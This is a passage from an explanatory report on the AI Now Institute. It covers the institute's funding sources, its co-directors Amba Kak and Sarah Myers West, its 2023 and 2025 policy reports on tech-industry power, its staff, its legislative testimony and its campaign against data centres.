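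The list is incomplete, so it cannot show what share of AI Now's budget any one funder provides. But a single funding decision can make a large difference, since MacArthur's February 2026 grant was larger than Ford's five grants combined, which totaled about $1.6 million over eight years.

AI Now answers the charge of dependence by saying that its funding generally supports broad goals, "is not earmarked to specific projects", and does not shape its results. It cites its published research as proof. Several of the grants fit that description, since Ford and MacArthur both gave general or core support. But MacArthur gave its $2 million specifically to expand AI Now's work on national security. Such a grant can affect what an institute studies without changing its conclusions, and AI Now's assurance about its results does not address that influence.

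The ban on corporate donors removes a more direct conflict of interest, because AI Now no longer takes money from the companies it investigates. It still allows money that originally came from the technology industry. Omidyar made his fortune at eBay, and the Mozilla Foundation owns Firefox's maker, which has long earned most of its income from Google's payments for search traffic. Neither fact gives Google or eBay a say in AI Now's work, but the institute's funding is closer to the industry than "no corporate donors" might suggest.

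Gebru faced the same objection at DAIR and told the *Washington Post* that if its research antagonised a funder, she would look for other philanthropic support. AI Now could do the same, although likely replacements are limited. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to AI Now and DAIR from the same pool in May 2026. An institute that fell out with one of the foundations behind that pool might find the others harder to approach.

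AI Now's separate legal status should eventually make its dependence easier to measure. It will have to disclose its total income and its leaders' pay in annual tax returns, though charities of its type can keep donors' names out of the public version. Holdings has no return on file for it yet.

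## Who runs AI Now now, and what have they changed?

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive directors, both worked there under the founders. They have shifted its focus from the flaws of particular AI systems to the power of the companies that build them, and they put more of its effort into campaigns.

### The two directors

Kak is a lawyer who trained in India and studied at Oxford as a Rhodes scholar. She advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and then worked on global policy at Mozilla. According to InfluenceWatch, she joined AI Now in September 2019 as director of global policy and programmes. She worked mainly on biometrics there, the technology that identifies people by their faces or other physical features.

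West came from academic research on the economics of the technology industry. She has a doctorate from USC's Annenberg school, which Crawford later joined. In a 2019 article, she used the term "data capitalism" for an economy in which companies gain power over people by collecting detailed information about them. She helped write AI Now's 2018 report, so she had been at the institute longer than Kak.

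Both spent about a year advising the FTC. Kak also sits on the board of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the Signal messaging service. Whittaker, who runs Signal, is AI Now's chief advisor.

### When they became co-executive directors

Kak was at first the more senior of the two. Kak (2023) gave her title as executive director and West's as managing director in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, delivered to a House subcommittee on 18 October 2023. Myers West (2023) used the same titles in her own *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, delivered to a Senate subcommittee on 13 December. Even then, each testified on behalf of both.

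In an update the following spring, AI Now wrote that the two would "continue to lead the Institute as co-Executive Directors". The update is undated, but it appears just below an item dated 4 April 2024 on AI Now's list of announcements, so the joint title probably began between mid-December 2023 and early April 2024. AI Now did not explain the change.

The earlier dates that InfluenceWatch took from LinkedIn probably mark other events. August 2018 is most likely when West joined AI Now, four months before the 2018 report came out. September 2022 is most likely when Kak became executive director, because Whittaker started at Signal that month.

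### The 2023 report

On 11 April 2023, about four months after leaving the FTC, Kak and Myers West set out their programme in *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, to which Whittaker contributed. The report's central claim was that "there is no AI without Big Tech", because AI depends on resources that only a few companies control.

One of these resources is data. Companies that already track people's behaviour on a large scale can build better consumer products and buy other companies to get more data. Another is computing power, which requires expensive chips, data centres and scarce engineers. Most AI start-ups have to rent it from the large companies, and Kak and West called these start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Kak and West also described a geopolitical advantage. Politicians who see AI as a race between the United States and China treat the companies as national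 assets, to be helped rather than restrained.

The point about start-ups is open to dispute. By 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. But both relied on larger companies for investment, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Kak and West could therefore argue that the start-ups had become powerful themselves but still depended on the older firms.

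Kak and West's main recommendation was to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to demonstrate before releasing an AI product that they were complying with the law and not causing harm, much as makers of food and medicine do. Journalists, researchers and regulators usually have to discover what a product has done wrong after its release. Kak and West also compared AI to finance, where particular failures are hard to predict but repeated crises have persuaded people that firms should have to show how they manage risk. They wanted some uses prohibited whatever a company could show, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions.

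They also wanted stronger data minimisation rules, which limit the personal information that companies may collect, use and keep. Such rules protect privacy and reduce the largest companies' data advantage. Kak made this case to the House subcommittee and asked Congress to pass a federal privacy law. She pointed out that Italy had used its privacy law to ban ChatGPT until OpenAI gave users more control over their data, and that the US had no comparable law.

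Myers West told the Senate subcommittee how companies use personal data to set prices. She cited an investigation of the car insurer Allstate, which had used an algorithm to predict which customers would tolerate a higher bill. Allstate raised some customers' rates by up to 20 per cent and others' by only 5 per cent. Mike Lee, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, had questioned the FTC's use of unpaid advisers the year before. Myers West told the senators that her role at the agency had been to support its enforcement work with technical expertise.

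### The 2025 report

In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote for a more political audience of people already fighting corporate power, economic injustice and authoritarianism. They warned that these readers would lose if they ignored the AI industry. About fifty people contributed or gave feedback, including officials of a nurses' union and several consumer groups, Timnit Gebru of DAIR, and a member of the UK AI Security Institute.

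The authors argued that powerful institutions mostly use AI "on us, not by us". Employers use it to monitor staff, and governments use it in immigration enforcement and to cut public services. The people affected often don't know that AI was used to judge them and can't contest the result. Their examples included MyCity, a New York project that they said had cost the city millions of dollars without tangible benefit to the public.

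They also called the AI boom a bubble. OpenAI had lost $5 billion, and they wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed "or are even on the horizon". This was too strong even then, because the same report described cloud companies raising prices after adding AI features and Meta investing heavily in AI for its advertising business. Their claim that AI often fails at basic tasks is also out of date, because the models have improved a great deal since. However, their argument about power doesn't depend on either claim, because a technology that works well and makes money can still concentrate control.

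Brennan and colleagues proposed a five-part plan for making AI "a fight about power, not progress":

- Present the AI industry as working against the interests of ordinary people, using disputes over data centres and over algorithms that set prices and wages.
- Help workers to organise, which the authors considered the clearest way to limit the industry's power.
- Pass "zero trust" laws, which assume that companies will not keep voluntary promises. These would ban the most harmful uses, regulate every stage of an AI system's life and stop companies from evaluating themselves.
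- Connect campaigns on separate issues, such as privacy, national security and competition.
- Promote innovation that does not have AI at its centre.

AI Now had already published a "zero trust" framework in August 2023 with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

### Comparison with the NYU years

AI Now's position on audits changed most clearly. In 2017 its founders proposed auditing as one remedy for "black box" systems. In 2023 the institute recommended that governments "displace audits as the primary policy response to harmful AI".

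Kak and West argued that audits by outsiders leave companies less responsible for finding the harms they cause, and that firms were selling audits although nobody had agreed on standards for them. They added that companies could support audits to avoid stricter rules. Washington state, for example, had passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's backing that required audits, when many campaigners wanted a ban on police use. Still, Kak and West wrote that in an ideal world audits would exist alongside clear standards and bans.

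Even if a company has to prove that its product is safe, someone independent must check the proof, and that check would look a lot like an audit. The proposal would change who pays for the evidence and what happens when it is missing, but it would still need the agreed tests that Whittaker said were lacking in 2017. Conservative critics have focused less on such problems than on AI Now's donors and its staff's government posts.

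The institute's attitude to AI has also hardened. In a press release, the AI Now Institute (2017) quoted Crawford as saying that AI "promises to help address some of the biggest challenges we face". One heading in *Artificial Power* is "It is time to build—just not AI".

Much else stayed the same. The founders had also called for an immediate stop to some uses of AI. Whittaker said in 2017 that bias had no technical "fix" and that people had to consider the inequality behind it, and Kak and West repeated the argument in 2023. Labour has been one of AI Now's subjects since its first symposium. Both generations of leaders have complained that talk of AI's distant future distracts from present harm.

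Independence from NYU probably did not cause the change in the institute's ideas. AI Now had been asking for stronger regulators since 2018, and Whittaker's 2021 essay had already traced the industry's power to its data and computing resources. Kak and West wrote that working in government "helped clarify the path" for them, and ChatGPT was released just as they were leaving the FTC. They also complained in 2023 that universities were "shutting down critical research centers", but named no university. AI Now left NYU rather than closing, so the remark is weak evidence about its own departure.

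### Staff and activities since independence

The AI Now Institute is still small, but it has grown quickly. It listed 14 people on its website in November 2025 and 21 a year later, counting advisers and fellows. They include a journalist in residence and specialists in health care, European policy and data centres. Kate Brennan, lead author of *Artificial Power*, is senior director.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist, is the most prominent technical specialist and works on safety and military uses of AI. AI Now published her paper on the risks of using commercial AI in military settings in October 2024, and another on how weakened safety standards endanger national security in April 2025. In December 2025 she criticised the US Department of Energy for planning to use generative AI in nuclear licensing. She believes AI should have to meet standards like those in other dangerous industries,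 such as aviation, with independent oversight and real penalties.

Khlaaf does not accept that AI might wipe out humanity. In September 2026 she called such warnings "fear-mongering" and said that unreliable AI in life-or-death settings was a much greater concern, according to a summary by the AI Now Institute. Her colleague Boyan Milanov argued the same month that "doomerism" has no scientific basis and that AI companies call for regulation so they can set their own standards. Companies may well benefit from these warnings, but the warnings could still be true. Many people who fear extinction want the same independent oversight as Khlaaf, so the two camps disagree less about regulation than about the reasons for it.

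AI Now's staff often testify to legislators, increasingly at city level too. The table lists their main appearances since the move.

| Date | Witness | Legislative body |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Kak | House subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce |
| December 2023 | West | Senate subcommittee on competition |
| July 2024 | Kak | Senate Commerce Committee |
| May 2025 | Kak | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
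| October 2025 | Alli Finn | Philadelphia City Council technology committee |
| June 2026 | Katie Wells | House subcommittee on workforce protections |
| June 2026 | West | Senate Banking Committee |
| October 2026 | Aashna Agarwal | New York City Council |

In May 2025 Kak opposed a proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. That September she spoke to the United Nations General Assembly about AI governance.

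Data centres have become one of AI Now's main campaign issues. In December 2025 it launched a report at an event where organisers discussed how to use policy to stop data centre expansion. The campaign fits the 2025 plan well, because data centres cause local disputes over land, electricity and tax breaks, and a city or state can act on these without waiting for Congress.

On 19 October 2026, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held the People's AI Assembly in New York. Mayor Zohran Mamdani told the audience that the spread of AI was not inevitable and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. The other speakers included the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy. According to a press summary AI Now posted, the crowd spilled onto the balconies and cheered Lina Khan.

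Several guests had close ties to the institute. Khan had appointed Kak and West to the FTC, Kak had served on Mamdani's transition team, and Karen Hao, who also spoke, sits on AI Now's board. The Assembly took place about two weeks before the midterm elections. As a charity, AI Now may campaign for policies but not for candidates.

The Assembly was advocacy, as are AI Now's statements on bills and its work against data centres. Khlaaf's papers and a 2023 study of the computing power behind AI are closer to conventional research. The two Landscape reports combine advocacy and research. They cite a lot of evidence, but AI Now selected it to support a programme it already favoured. At NYU, AI Now addressed its recommendations mostly to governments and companies. It now also helps to organise the people who put pressure on them.
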